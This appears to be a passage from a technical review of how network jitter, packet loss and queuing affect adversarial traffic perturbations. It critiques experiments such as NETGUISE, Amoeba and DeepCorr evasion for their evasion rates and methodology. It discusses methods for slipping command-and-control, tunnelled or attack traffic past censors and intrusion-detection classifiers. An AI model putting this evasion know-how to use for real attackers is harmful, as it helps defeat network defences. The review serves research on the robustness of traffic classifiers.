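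An adversary can also deliberately add random disturbance. Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations*, disguised attacks with NetEm, a Linux tool that delays, drops, duplicates and reorders packets. One setting dropped 25 per cent of packets, and another delayed packets by an average of 5 seconds. The individual delays and losses were random, but the attacker chose the settings. That noise is part of the perturbation, so a model should include it in x′ and reserve K for the network beyond the attacker's machine.

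### Delay and jitter

The simplest channel adds a constant base delay b to every packet. If packet i leaves at time Tᵢ and has jitter Jᵢ, it arrives at

Rᵢ = Tᵢ + b + Jᵢ.

Gaussian jitter simplifies the mathematics, as the limit derived in the previous section shows, but it can produce negative delays, which are impossible. If total delay has a mean of 3 ms and a standard deviation of 3 ms, about 16 per cent of packets get a negative delay. An emulator has to replace those values, which raises the mean and reduces the jitter.

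*Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (Houmansadr, Kiyavash and Borisov, 2012) starts by assuming that delays are independent and exponentially distributed. The difference between two such delays has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If the change in the gap between two packets has a standard deviation of 10 ms, a Laplace distribution puts 13 per cent of changes within 1 ms of zero and 1.4 per cent beyond 30 ms, compared with 8 per cent and 0.3 per cent for a Gaussian.

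Houmansadr and colleagues compared this model with jitter measured on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, and found that the real changes were more often close to zero and less often extreme than in the model. They called the model conservative because it exaggerates the noise that their watermark must survive. For someone defending a classifier, the same error is dangerous because it makes adversarial perturbations look more fragile than they are. The model also treats the changes in successive gaps as independent, the mistake described in the previous section.

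*Invisible Flow Watermarks for Channels with Dependent Substitution, Deletion, and Bursty Insertion* (2013) combines Laplace jitter with deleted and inserted packets. Detection accuracy for its watermark was over 98 per cent at jitter of up to 20 ms but fell sharply above 40 ms. The design assumed 10 ms of jitter, estimated from earlier experiments. Any conclusion that a pattern survives depends on the evidence for this kind of estimate.

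Gamma, Pareto and log-normal distributions can represent delays that are usually short and occasionally very long. In *DPDS*, Zink, Ihle and Menth (2026) included the gamma distribution in their network emulator because an earlier study had found that Internet delays follow a gamma distribution shifted by a constant. They advise against the log-normal distribution for correlated delays because its rare, very long delays held up so many later packets that the average delay and jitter had not settled after ten simulated minutes.

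The delay distribution does not determine the order in which packets arrive. Suppose two packets leave 2 ms apart and draw delays of 18 and 12 ms. If the model permits reordering, they arrive at 18 and 14 ms, so the second packet arrives first. If they share a first-in, first-out queue, the second must wait and both arrive at 18 ms. The queue raises the second packet's delay from 12 to 16 ms, so the delays no longer follow the distribution that the evaluator specified.

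Zink and colleagues measured this error in simulation. They configured a mean delay of 10 ms with independent jitter and no reordering. In the worst case, the mean delay was more than 110 per cent too high and the jitter 70 per cent too low. But their streams sent a packet at least every 0.12 ms, and the error would be much smaller in a flow where the gaps between packets are long compared with the jitter.

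Correlated delays reduce the problem, because neighbouring packets then have similar delays and rarely need to overtake one another. Zink and colleagues generate them with a moving average,

Dᵢ = αDᵢ₋₁ + (1 − α)Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is a fresh random delay and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous delay carries over. Averaging also shrinks the variation. The variance of D is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times the variance of C. With α = 0.9 and fresh delays that have a standard deviation of 20 ms, the packets experience only 4.6 ms of jitter. To obtain 20 ms, the fresh delays need a standard deviation of 87 ms. According to Zink and colleagues, none of the earlier emulators that offer this kind of averaging makes the correction.

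A fixed α also makes the modelled network fluctuate faster merely because the perturbation adds packets. With α = 0.9, the influence of a fresh delay halves after about 6.6 packets, which is 132 ms in a flow with a packet every 20 ms. If dummy packets double the packet rate, it halves after 66 ms. Zink and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the half-life in milliseconds and recalculating α from the current packet rate.

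### Independent and bursty loss

If each packet has the same independent chance of loss, one number describes the whole loss process. But real networks often drop several packets close together, for example when a queue is full or a radio signal fades. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this with two hidden states, a good one in which the channel drops few or no packets and a bad one in which it drops many. The channel may switch states after each packet.

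Suppose the channel moves from good to bad with probability p = 0.01 and from bad to good with probability r = 0.25. It drops half of the packets in the bad state and none in the good state. The channel is in the bad state for a fraction

p / (p + r) = 0.01 / 0.26 ≈ 3.8 per cent

of packets, so the mean loss rate is half of that, about 1.9 per cent. A bad spell lasts four packets on average and a good one lasts a hundred.

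To find how often a 30-packet flow loses nothing, let Gₙ be the probability that the first n packets all arrive and the channel is then in the good state, and let Bₙ be the same for the bad state. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld (2008), in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, give recursions that reduce in this case to

Gₙ₊₁ = 0.99 Gₙ + 0.25 × 0.5 Bₙ

Bₙ₊₁ = 0.01 Gₙ + 0.75 × 0.5 Bₙ.

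The factor of 0.5 is the chance that a packet survives the bad state. Starting from G₀ = 0.962 and B₀ = 0.038, thirty steps give G₃₀ + B₃₀ ≈ 0.77. About 72 per cent of flows stay in the good state throughout, and another 5 per cent enter the bad state but lose no packets.

The table compares this channel with independent loss at the same mean rate. The last column shows a simplified version of the model in which the bad state drops every packet.

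| | Gilbert–Elliott example | Independent loss | Simplified two-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss rate | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chance of loss straight after a lost packet | 37.5% | 1.9% | 37.5% |
| 30-packet flows that lose nothing | 77% | 56% | 69% |
| Average losses in flows that lose any | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

If a perturbation needs all 30 packets in their places, a model with independent loss predicts that it will arrive intact in 56 per cent of flows, but the true figure is 77 per cent. The simplified model, which matches both the mean loss rate and the chance that one loss follows another, still underestimates this share by 8 percentage points.

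Haßlinger and Hohlfeld therefore fit the model to how much the loss count varies between windows of the same length, for many window lengths. In the example, the loss count in a 30-packet window has a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 0.75 if losses were independent. They tested the approach on recorded backbone traffic, calculating which packets would have been lost on a slower link. Two-state models came fairly close to the mean and variance over several time scales.

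Home connections may need a richer model. In *A two-level Markov model for packet loss in UDP/IP-based real-time video applications*, Ellis, Pezaros and colleagues measured broadband lines in the UK and Finland. They judged that no good model existed for packet loss on such paths, and proposed one with two levels of states.

The standard Gilbert–Elliott model also updates its state once per packet. If dummy packets double the packet rate, a bad spell in the model still lasts four packets on average, but a real 80 ms fade that used to cover four packets would now cover eight. An evaluator who tests dummy packets should make state changes depend on elapsed time instead.

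### Queues and the sensor's clock

A queue produces delay, correlation and loss through a single mechanism. If one packet waits W, takes s/c to transmit (its size s divided by the link capacity c), and the next arrives after a gap A, then the next packet waits

max(0, W + s/c − A).

If the queue has no room for a packet, the router drops it. The calculation must include the other traffic on the link, because that traffic usually fills most of the queue.

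Suppose ten packets of 300 bytes reach an idle 10 Mbit/s link at the same time. Each takes 0.24 ms to transmit, so the last one waits about 2.2 ms. If the sender has padded them to 1,500 bytes, each takes 1.2 ms. If the router's buffer holds 10,000 bytes, not counting the packet being transmitted, it has room for only six of the other nine, so the router drops three. The last packet to get through waits 7.2 ms.

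An evaluator should build K as a chain of stages in the order that packets meet them, with the sensor last, because the order affects delay. A lost packet delays the packets behind it at a busy link only if the network drops it after that link.

A constant clock error at the sensor cancels out of every gap between packets, as a constant delay does. Rounding to the nearest millisecond typically adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 ms to each timestamp and 0.41 ms to each gap, which is negligible beside 20 ms of jitter.

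### When the traffic changes the channel, and the channel changes the traffic

The earlier bottleneck experiment by Wu and colleagues showed that padding and dummy packets add load, which lengthens queues and can cause loss. A simple model that gives the clean and perturbed flows the same jitter and loss rate leaves out these effects.

Some defences for the anonymity network Tor add dummy packets to hide which website a person is visiting. In *Padding-only Defenses Add Delay in Tor*, Witwer, Holland and Hopper simulated their use across the whole network and found that they cause delay by lengthening queues. Many researchers had long regarded these defences as free of delay because they never hold back a real packet. Lantern, an online collection of research summaries, reports a similar result from *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (2026). Two padding defences, FRONT and Break-Pad,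 added no delay when there was no bottleneck, but increased delay by 111 and 333 per cent respectively under a simulated limit on packets per second.

Padding one flow barely changes delay or loss on a large backbone link. The effect matters when the sender's own access link is nearly full or when thousands of senders pad at once. A model can capture it by including the link's capacity and queue in θ and calculating delay and loss from the traffic instead of fixing them in advance.

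The channel also changes what the sender transmits next. When TCP detects a loss, it retransmits the data, as described earlier, and its congestion control usually slows the sender down. The flow x′ is therefore still being determined during transmission, so the model has to run step by step, with each new packet depending on which acknowledgements have come back.

Packet loss beyond the sensor can change what the sender transmits later, so the evaluator should split the path at the sensor and model each part with its own kernel. K₁ covers the path before the sensor and determines what the sensor records. K₂ covers the path after it. K₂ cannot remove packets from the sensor's record, but it affects the acknowledgements and, through them, later packets.

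Suppose the sensor is close to the sender. The path drops 0.1 per cent of packets before the sensor and 1.9 per cent of the remainder after it, with each packet dropped independently. Only 3 per cent of 30-packet flows lose a packet before the sensor, but 45 per cent lose one somewhere on the path, and the sender may react to that loss. A model that includes only losses before the sensor would miss most of the disturbance.

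Delay alone can also start the reaction. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for network conditions in which a protocol performs badly. In one case it examines, delay on a simulated path suddenly fell, so later packets overtook earlier ones, and the sender retransmitted a packet that had been delayed but not dropped. Because of a bug, the Linux kernel then mishandled the duplicate, and the connection stalled until a timer expired.

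The simple model is sometimes good enough. A sender needs about one round trip to learn of a loss, so a short burst sent within one round trip ends before congestion control can change it. Plain UDP does not react to loss, although the program using it may.

### Four ways to run the model

An evaluator can add noise to recorded flows, send packets through an emulator, replay conditions measured on a real path, or use a live network. The methods differ in which of the feedbacks they can reproduce.

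| Method | Can padding add delay and loss? | Can the sender react to loss? | Can the evaluator repeat the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to recorded flows | No | No | Yes |
| Emulation | Yes, if the emulator limits capacity | Yes | Mostly |
| Replay of measured conditions | Only if the replay includes capacity and a queue | Yes | Mostly |
| Live network | Yes | Yes | No |

**Adding noise to recorded flows** is fast enough for millions of trials, but the noise must resemble what a network does. *obfsgen* (2026), which generates disguised traffic for encrypted tunnels, makes both good and doubtful choices in its tests. When it deletes a packet, it adds the gap before that packet to the next gap, so later packets keep their original times, as a sensor would record them after an unrepaired loss.

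The timing noise in *obfsgen* multiplies each gap between packets by a random factor. A typical factor turns a gap of 20 ms into about 6 or 70 ms, and a gap of 1 second into about 0.3 or 3.5 seconds. Network jitter does not grow in proportion to the gap, so anyone who reused this noise as a channel model would greatly overestimate the disturbance to long gaps. *obfsgen* added the noise to check whether distance measures could detect altered flows, and set its strength so that most values would move into a different bin.

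Adding independent noise to each gap between packets causes a further error, because the noise accumulates. Jitter of 2 ms on each packet's arrival time changes the total duration of a 30-packet flow by about 2.8 ms. If the evaluator instead adds an independent error of 2.8 ms to each of the 29 gaps, the duration changes by about 15 ms. The evaluator should therefore add the noise to the arrival times and compute the gaps from them.

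**Emulation** sends real packets through a computer that delays and drops them, so real TCP software can react to the delays and losses. The Linux manual's *tc-netem(8)* page lists uniform, normal, Pareto and mixed delay distributions, as well as independent and Gilbert–Elliott loss. By default, NetEm lets packets overtake one another when jitter is large. The user can prevent this by adding a first-in, first-out queue, but the actual delays then differ from the requested ones.

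The Linux manual also warns that the kernel's timer limits precision and that the correlation setting is only an approximation. Users can fix a random seed to reproduce loss and corruption, but the manual does not state that this also reproduces delay. *TheaterQ* (Ottens, Hielscher and German, 2025) reports that NetEm does not reorder packets correctly when the user also limits capacity. An emulator can also disturb timing itself, as the one built by Zink and colleagues does when it handles packets in batches of up to 16 to gain speed, which makes traffic burstier. An evaluator should record traffic on both sides of the emulator to check how it changed the traffic.

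Emulator settings represent a real channel only if they were measured on one. Homoliak and colleagues used 25 per cent packet loss to make attacks look unusual, so that figure would be a poor guide to how an ordinary path affects traffic.

**Replay of measured conditions** preserves patterns that simple distributions miss, such as the periodic delay spikes on Starlink. A recording that lists one delay per packet fits only the traffic that produced it. A dummy packet inserted at position 5 would take the delay recorded for the original fifth packet, and every later packet would also take the wrong delay. Ottens and colleagues instead replay a timeline of delay, capacity, loss rate and queue limit, which applies to whatever packets arrive. Their software can also preserve the order of packets that share a route.

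Even a timeline can mislead if the original traffic influenced the measurements. Replaying a recording for a new sender assumes that the sender's behaviour would not have changed it, which *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the exogenous trace assumption. The paper tests this assumption on video streaming, where a player that requests larger pieces of video can achieve a higher measured speed on the same link. A conventional simulator that replayed recorded speeds predicted that a retuned player would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival. When the retuned player was deployed to real users, it stalled only 0.7 times as often as the rival.

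Applying delays recorded from an unpadded flow to a padded one creates the same problem. Alomar and colleagues use data from a randomised trial of several streaming algorithms to estimate hidden conditions that the player does not influence, such as link capacity, and then predict what a different player would have experienced. Here, θ should contain capacity and competing traffic rather than the delays recorded from one flow.

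**A live network** includes the behaviour a model might omit, but the evaluator can test only the conditions that occur during the run. The clean and perturbed flows cannot be sent through identical jitter and loss, and conditions drift. If all the clean flows are sent in the morning and all the perturbed ones in the evening, evening congestion will look like an effect of the perturbation. Sending the two kinds in random order avoids this, but the chosen paths may still be unrepresentative.

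### Fitting the parameters and checking the result

To fit a channel model, the evaluator sends ordinary traffic over the path and records it at both ends. Matching packets between the two recordings shows how long each packet was delayed and which packets were lost. Measurements at different hours show how θ varies.

Estimating loss parameters requires long recordings. The Gilbert–Elliott example has a bad spell about once every 104 packets, so a recording of 1,000 packets contains about ten, enough to estimate their average length only to within about 30 per cent. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld note that Gilbert's original fitting method, which uses the frequencies of short loss patterns, can return probabilities below zero or above one when a recording is short.

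Emulators can instead be fitted to match a real path's overall performance. *Pantheon*, a testbed for congestion-control research, uses five settings: link capacity, a constant delay, a queue limit, a loss rate, and a choice between steady and randomly varying capacity. An automated search adjusts them until about a dozen congestion-control algorithms achieve roughly the same average speed and 95th-percentile delay in the emulator as on the real path. These targets suit a test of download performance, but they do not guarantee realistic gaps between packets, which many traffic classifiers use.

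A better check compares the model with the real path on held-out recordings, using quantities not used in fitting. Useful ones are the changes in gaps between neighbouring packets, the lengths of loss bursts and the share of flows that arrive intact. The classifier should also give clean flows each label about as often after the model as after the real path.

*obfsgen* trains classifiers to separate original flows from altered ones. An evaluator could also check the channel model this way, by training a classifier to tell flows that crossed the real path from flows that crossed the model. If the classifier does no better than chance on new flows, it has found no difference. If it does better, the features it relies on show what the channel model gets wrong.

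### Conditions chosen as a worst case

Ahmed and colleagues' system searches for a sequence of network conditions that makes one protocol perform much worse than another, or much worse than the link allows. A random channel model instead describes what usually happens. In the search, capacity may range from 1 to 100 megabits per second and delay from 5 to 100 ms, with each combination lasting between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Packets are lost only when a buffer overflows. In two sets of pairwise comparisons among 17 Linux versions of TCP, the search found harmful conditions in 448 of 544 cases.

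For adversarial traffic, a random model gives the average net evasion rate over likely values of θ, while a worst-case search gives the highest rate over all permitted values. The highest rate is a useful bound, especially if the adversary can choose when and where to send. But it doesn't indicate how often the conditions that produce it occur, and it depends heavily on the permitted range. If that range includes a path with almost no jitter or loss, the search may return that path, where the perturbation arrives unchanged.

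The search should vary the channel conditions and leave each packet's delay and loss to chance. If it could choose every packet's delay separately, it could create an adversarial pattern in a clean flow by itself, and the channel would no longer be an uncontrolled disturbance. Ahmed and colleagues keep each setting for at least half a second, so their search cannot pick delays packet by packet.

Selecting the highest score also exaggerates the result, because the winning conditions probably benefited from lucky draws. Ahmed and colleagues found that the top-scoring conditions scored lower on average when rerun. They therefore reserve a tenth of the search time for retesting the best candidates, then take a new measurement of the winner. They see such searches as complementing realistic tests, not replacing them.

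## What do experiments on packet networks show?

Testing whether an adversarial perturbation survives transmission requires altering a flow, sending it through a channel with jitter or packet loss, and classifying what arrives. Few published experiments do this; most alter recorded traffic and pass it directly to the classifier, including some whose results mention jitter or packet loss.

### When the disturbance happens

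Suppose an experimenter records video calls over a congested mobile link, pads the recorded packets and gives them to a classifier. The recordings contain the link's jitter and loss, but the padded packets never cross the link. The experiment can show whether the method works on irregular traffic, but not whether the padding would still work after crossing such a link.

If the experimenter pads the packets before sending them over the mobile link, as happens in real use, the link's disturbance comes after the perturbation and can erase it.

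The word "jitter" can also mislead, because some papers use it for delays that the adversary adds on purpose. In those papers, "50 ms of jitter" is the size of the perturbation, not the amount of network noise it withstood.

### A replay through a test network

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest test with the disturbance in the right place. Their system, NETGUISE, runs at both ends of an encrypted tunnel, so it can pad and delay packets in both directions before they pass a censor's classifier. The classifier uses the first 30 packets, and the attack succeeds only if the flow is classified as one chosen application that the censor permits.

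The test used VANT, a data set of traffic recorded inside virtual private networks. Wu and colleagues took two kinds of traffic that a censor might block: internet calls, and "command-and-control" traffic, which includes proxies and covert tunnels. They disguised each kind once as streaming and once as chat, for four cases in total.

They then replayed 50 altered flows per case through Mininet, software that emulates a network on one computer. A software switch connected a client, a proxy and a server, and the sensor recorded packets at the switch port facing the client. Four classifiers labelled the recordings, and the evasion rate was 80.1 per cent. Unaltered copies of the flows, replayed in the same way, received the target label 3.2 per cent of the time, so the net evasion rate was 76.9 percentage points.

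The two cases that relied mainly on padding lost about 1.5 points compared with flows classified without a replay, and the two that relied more on timing lost about 3. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to about 2 ms of scheduling jitter in the testbed.

Their overhead figures imply roughly how large the perturbations were. The evasion rates in this table are for one classifier, before the replay.

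| Case | Evasion rate | Average padding per packet | Average delay added per gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control as streaming | 85.8% | 62 bytes | 13 ms |
| Calls as streaming | 85.1% | 53 bytes | 2 ms |
| Command-and-control as chat | 80.2% | 28 bytes | 20 ms |
| Calls as chat | 78.5% | 28 bytes | 4 ms |

The two chat cases relied more on timing than the others. For command-and-control traffic, the added delay was about ten times the testbed's jitter, so unsurprisingly most of the effect survived. For calls, the delay was only about twice the jitter, but those flows also carried about 28 bytes of padding per packet, which jitter does not change. Neither case involved a perturbation of timing alone.

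The testbed also disturbed client packets very little before recording them, because the sensor was one switch port away from the client. On the urban 5G link described earlier, by contrast, delay sometimes exceeded the median by more than 100 ms. Wu and colleagues sent the packets with tcpreplay, which transmits a recording without waiting for replies, so no TCP software could merge the data, resend it or slow down.

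### How much 50 flows per case can show

With 50 flows in a case, each flow accounts for 2 percentage points. For a single classifier, a fall of 1.5 points is therefore less than one flow per case. Averaging over four classifiers gives finer steps but adds less information than those steps suggest, because a flow that only just fools one classifier may only just fool another.

The one strength of Wu and colleagues' design is that it compares the same flows with and without the replay, so only flows whose label changed affect the difference. The padding cases total 100 flows and 400 classifier decisions, as do the timing cases, so a fall of 1.5 points is 6 decisions and a fall of 3 points is 12.

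If jitter affected both groups equally, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24 per cent of the time, assuming that all 400 decisions were independent and no flow changed label in the adversary's favour. Decisions about the same flow are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. There is good theoretical reason to expect jitter to harm timing more than padding, but this experiment does not establish it.

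The overall result is much more certain. For 200 flows, a rate of 80.1 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so this testbed clearly did not neutralise the perturbations.

Measuring the smaller effect would take many more flows. If the replay changed the label of 5 per cent of flows, an experimenter would need about 2,000 flows in each group for a difference of 1.5 percentage points to reach two standard errors.

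### A load test without an evasion rate

Wu and colleagues ran the load test described earlier on a 50-megabit-per-second link at five levels of load, with room for 256 packets in each queue. The first four columns below are their results. The last column is a calculation of how often all 30 packets of a flow would arrive if losses were independent.

| Load before padding | Load after padding | Largest queue (packets, both directions) | Packets dropped | Flows arriving whole |
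|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.9% | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 27 | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 92.9% | 83 | 0% | 100% |
| 100% | 123.7% | 217 | 1.84% | 57% |
| 125% | 154.3% | 356 | 4.26% | 27% |

Wu and colleagues report only queues, drops and reordering, not an evasion rate for the flows that came through, so the missing test of loss after the perturbation has still not been done. The last column suggests that loss could have affected evasion, although bursty loss would leave more flows intact.

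Even the run at 75 per cent load would have been a harder test than the replay. It lost no packets, but its queues held up to 92.6 kilobytes. If most of that data was queued in one direction, the last packet in the queue waited about 15 ms, several times the jitter in the replay.

The load test also lacks a control with unpadded flows. At 125 per cent load, these would have overflowed the queue too, so padding caused only part of the 4.26 per cent loss.

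### Large falls with other causes

Wu and colleagues report much larger falls in evasion elsewhere in the same paper. None of them involved sending altered packets over a network.

| What changed | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Later packets hidden, VPN traffic | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| Later packets hidden, mobile traffic | 81.8% | 5.6% |
| System trained on video traffic, used on mobile traffic | 81.5% | 48.5% |
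| System trained on VPN traffic, used on mobile traffic | 81.5% | 42.1% |

The rates of about 82 per cent come from a setting in which the system sees all 30 packets before it alters the first. That is impossible on a live connection unless the sender holds back the whole window, and Wu and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound. When they hid the later packets, the system had to choose each change using only the packets already sent. The resulting fall in the rates measures how much the system had gained from seeing the later packets.

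The two settings also differ in when the classifier decides. The lower figures average over decisions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets, while the upper ones use all 30. This difference explains little of the fall, because the rate for VPN traffic stayed between 25 and 38 per cent at every decision point, and the rate for mobile traffic was only 7.1 per cent after 30 packets. Random padding and delay achieved 3.2 per cent on the mobile data set.

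Jitter may have contributed to the mobile result in another way. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the variability of the first packets in mobile flows, which makes it harder to steer a flow towards a chosen label. Variation before the perturbation can hinder an adversary by making the traffic harder to predict, even if nothing later erases the perturbation.

In the last two rows of the table, the system was trained without any mobile traffic. Wu and colleagues cite radio scheduling and different packet-size limits as reasons for the fall. But the data sets also cover different applications, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the network from the effect of the content.

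The 81.8 per cent evasion rate for mobile traffic shows that jitter in the input did little harm, but not what jitter on the way to the classifier would do. Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that their method works in noisy conditions, because the recordings contain a lot of jitter. However, the system received every irregular gap before it chose any delay. The same limitation applies to their video data set, where the evasion rate was 85.7 per cent. They collected part of it while deliberately varying capacity, loss and delay, and altered the flows afterwards.

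### Loss during data collection

The best-known figures on packet loss come from tests of *Amoeba*, a 2023 method. The researchers set up a Tor client on a university campus and a Tor entry point in Google's cloud. The client visited the front pages of 25,000 popular websites with and without Tor. The Deep Fingerprinting classifier learned to recognise the Tor flows with 99 per cent accuracy. *Amoeba* then learned by trial and error to alter Tor flows so that the classifier labelled them as ordinary browsing.

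To study loss, the researchers collected the Tor data again while dropping 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 per cent of packets in both directions. They trained *Amoeba* at each loss rate and tested it at all of them.

| Loss in the training data | Evasion rate when the test data had the same loss | Change at other loss rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | −8.2 to −6.4 |
| 2.5% | 88.8% | −0.2 to 0 |
| 5% | 94.2% | −2.0 to −1.2 |
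| 7.5% | 94.2% | −1.8 to +0.8 |
| 10% | 92.0% | −1.2 to +0.6 |

For the first row, the network dropped packets while the researchers were recording the flows, and *Amoeba* altered the recordings afterwards, so no altered packet was ever lost. The loss added retransmissions, and the irregular timing that comes with them, to the flows that *Amoeba* started from. The row therefore doesn't show that packet loss undoes about 8 per cent of attacks.

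The results support this reading. If loss had reduced evasion by removing altered packets, higher loss should have reduced it further. At 2.5 per cent independent loss, about 47 per cent of 30-packet sequences arrive whole, and at 10 per cent only about 4 per cent do. Yet evasion fell by 8.2 points at 2.5 per cent loss and by 7.4 points at 10 per cent. The drop seems to have depended much more on whether the training data contained any retransmissions than on how many it contained.

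The evasion rates above 90 per cent may overstate the attack's effect, because heavy packet loss could also make unaltered Tor flows look less like Tor to the classifier. *Amoeba* does not report how often unaltered flows escaped detection at each level of loss, so readers cannot calculate the net evasion rate.

The experiment still suggests that an adversary should include bad network conditions in training data. Even then, the altered flows might not survive those conditions. Jitter would probably do them little harm, since *Amoeba* changed packet sizes far more than timing. Added delay made up less than 11 per cent of a flow's duration against every classifier tested. The greater danger is that TCP merges split packets, as described earlier.

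Sending the flows live would also have been difficult, because *Amoeba* needed 0.37 ms to choose each change and 67.5 per cent of the gaps between successive packets in the same direction were shorter than that. The researchers suggested storing successful patterns in advance and fitting real data into them, and used their recordings to estimate the overhead.

### Jitter as the perturbation

*Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2021) first appeared in 2020 as *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*. One of its main experiments is on flow correlation, which matches traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it to identify who is communicating with whom. The adversary here is a Tor relay that protects users by delaying packets slightly, so that a neural network called DeepCorr no longer matches the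 two flows.

In the headline result, delays with a standard deviation of 50 ms cut DeepCorr's true-positive rate, the share of genuine matches it finds, from 90 to 20 per cent. The exact fall depends on the setting. The rate drops from 96 to 40 per cent in one set of results, and from 79 to 21 per cent in another that allows one false match in 10,000.

The 50 ms is the adversary's own delay. The researchers added it to recorded Tor flows and passed the result directly to DeepCorr without adding other noise. Any natural jitter was already in the recordings.

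In a second comparison, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, random delays with a standard deviation of 20 ms lowered DeepCorr's true-positive rate from 0.88 to 0.78. Delays with the same standard deviation, but chosen to fool the model, lowered it to 0.68, or to 0.71 when they also had to follow a distribution typical of network jitter. Random delays therefore caused at least half as large a drop as the chosen delays. Without the random-delay control, an evaluator would have attributed the whole drop to the adversary.

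Flow correlation is a special case because the adversary only needs to prevent a match, and further jitter on the path would probably help. Wu and colleagues' system must obtain one particular label, which is harder, and later noise can cause it to fail in many more ways.

The same method worked against Var-CNN, a model that identifies which website a Tor user is visiting. Var-CNN misidentifies about 7 per cent of unaltered flows. Delays chosen by the method raised that share to 37.7 per cent when their standard deviation was 5 ms, 68.1 per cent at 10 ms and 96.6 per cent at 20 ms. When the delays had to resemble natural jitter, the corresponding shares were 22.7, 38.7 and 91.5 per cent.

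Delays of 5 or 10 ms are no larger than the jitter on many wireless paths, so these experiments are especially worth repeating with noise added after the perturbation. The outcome is hard to predict because Var-CNN reads up to 5,000 packets, and under the limit derived earlier, even a weak pattern could stand out from independent jitter over that many packets.

### Timing changes in industrial traffic

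Industrial networks are a natural place to look for timing attacks because their traffic is very regular. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026) studied Modbus TCP, a protocol that control computers use to poll sensors and machines on a fixed schedule. They used a public data set of normal and malicious traffic from a simulated electrical substation. The attacker controlled a different device in each of three scenarios: a device outside the industrial network, an operator's console inside it, and a field device.

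Galli and colleagues altered stored packet captures in five ways, without sending the altered packets over a network. Two of the alterations added "jitter", which here means delaying a malicious packet by up to the time remaining before the next packet. Two added padding, and one combined jitter with padding. They computed flow features from the altered captures and gave them to three classifiers based on decision trees. The detection rate, the share of malicious flows that a classifier caught, fell below 0.5 in 31 of the 45 combinations.

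| Attacker's position | Detection of unaltered attacks | With maximum delay | With padding on every packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside device | 0.999–1.000 | 0.996–0.999 | 0.000–0.339 |
| Operator's console | 0.781–0.844 | 0.183–0.271 | 0.418–0.786 |
| Field device | 0.905–0.948 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.000–0.108 |

Adding delay barely helped the outside attacker. Galli and colleagues suggest that queues and routing already vary the timing of traffic between network segments, so a little more variation makes no difference. If they are right, the classifier would have learned to ignore timing because of channel noise, and this would have protected it.

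The experiment does not test that explanation, because it did not vary the network's own jitter. The data came from software containers that imitate industrial devices, and there may have been little real queuing between them. Padding every packet cut detection of the outside attacker from almost 1 to at most 0.339, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the classifiers were probably recognising those attacks by packet size. If a classifier does not need timing, delaying packets will not help an attack evade it, however much jitter the network has.

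Another result shows that a second disturbance can undo a perturbation. When the attacker controlled the operator's console, maximum delay reduced one classifier's detection rate to 0.271 and another's to 0.216. Adding padding as well brought the rates back to 0.779 and 0.823, close to those for unaltered attacks. The attacker chose to add the padding, but a network that changed the same features might have a similar effect.

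In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2025) generated altered attack traffic and tested it on recorded data sets against nine neural networks. They acknowledge that a change in network layout or traffic load could make their altered traffic match normal traffic less closely. They simulated jitter by changing the gaps between packets by up to 10 per cent, but only in harmless traffic used to train a more robust classifier. This does not show whether the changes to the attack traffic would survive jitter.

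### Jitter on disguised tunnel traffic

*obfsgen* comes closer to the right test. Its evaluation varies the delay and jitter of the path that its disguised traffic crosses, and a detector scores how unusual each flow looks. The evaluation measures success by the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen disguised flow as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing.

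Raising the round-trip time from 10 to 200 ms changed the AUC by at most 0.02, which fits the rule that constant delay mostly cancels out. Jitter had a clear effect once it approached 1 ms, the shortest time interval the detector distinguishes. With 10 ms of jitter, the AUC was 0.08 to 0.22 higher than without jitter.

Jitter made the disguised flows easier to detect, but *obfsgen* also replayed recorded flows over the same path as a baseline, and their AUC rose by as much. The detector had been trained on normal traffic without that jitter, so it scored any jittered flow as unusual, whether disguised or replayed. A defender who trained the detector on traffic from their own network would probably see a smaller effect.

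This experiment applies the disturbance after the change and includes a control, but its scope is narrower. *obfsgen* is designed to make a flow look normal in general, while the attacks above are designed to cause a particular error in a particular model. The comparison also covers only delay and jitter, not packet loss.

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) adds jitter to unaltered flows. It increases each gap between packets by a random amount of up to 20 ms, which lengthens a recording of 5,000 packets by about 50 seconds. The true-positive rate fell by about 0.03 for Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only packet directions, and by about 0.06 for Tik-Tok. Other classifiers that depend more on timing were more sensitive. These results show how well the classifiers tolerate jitter, but not whether an adversarial change would survive it.

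### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have sent adversarial flows over a real or emulated wide-area path with both jitter and loss, and then compared their labels with those of unaltered flows. The closest is the replay by Wu and colleagues, which had about 2 ms of jitter and no reported loss.

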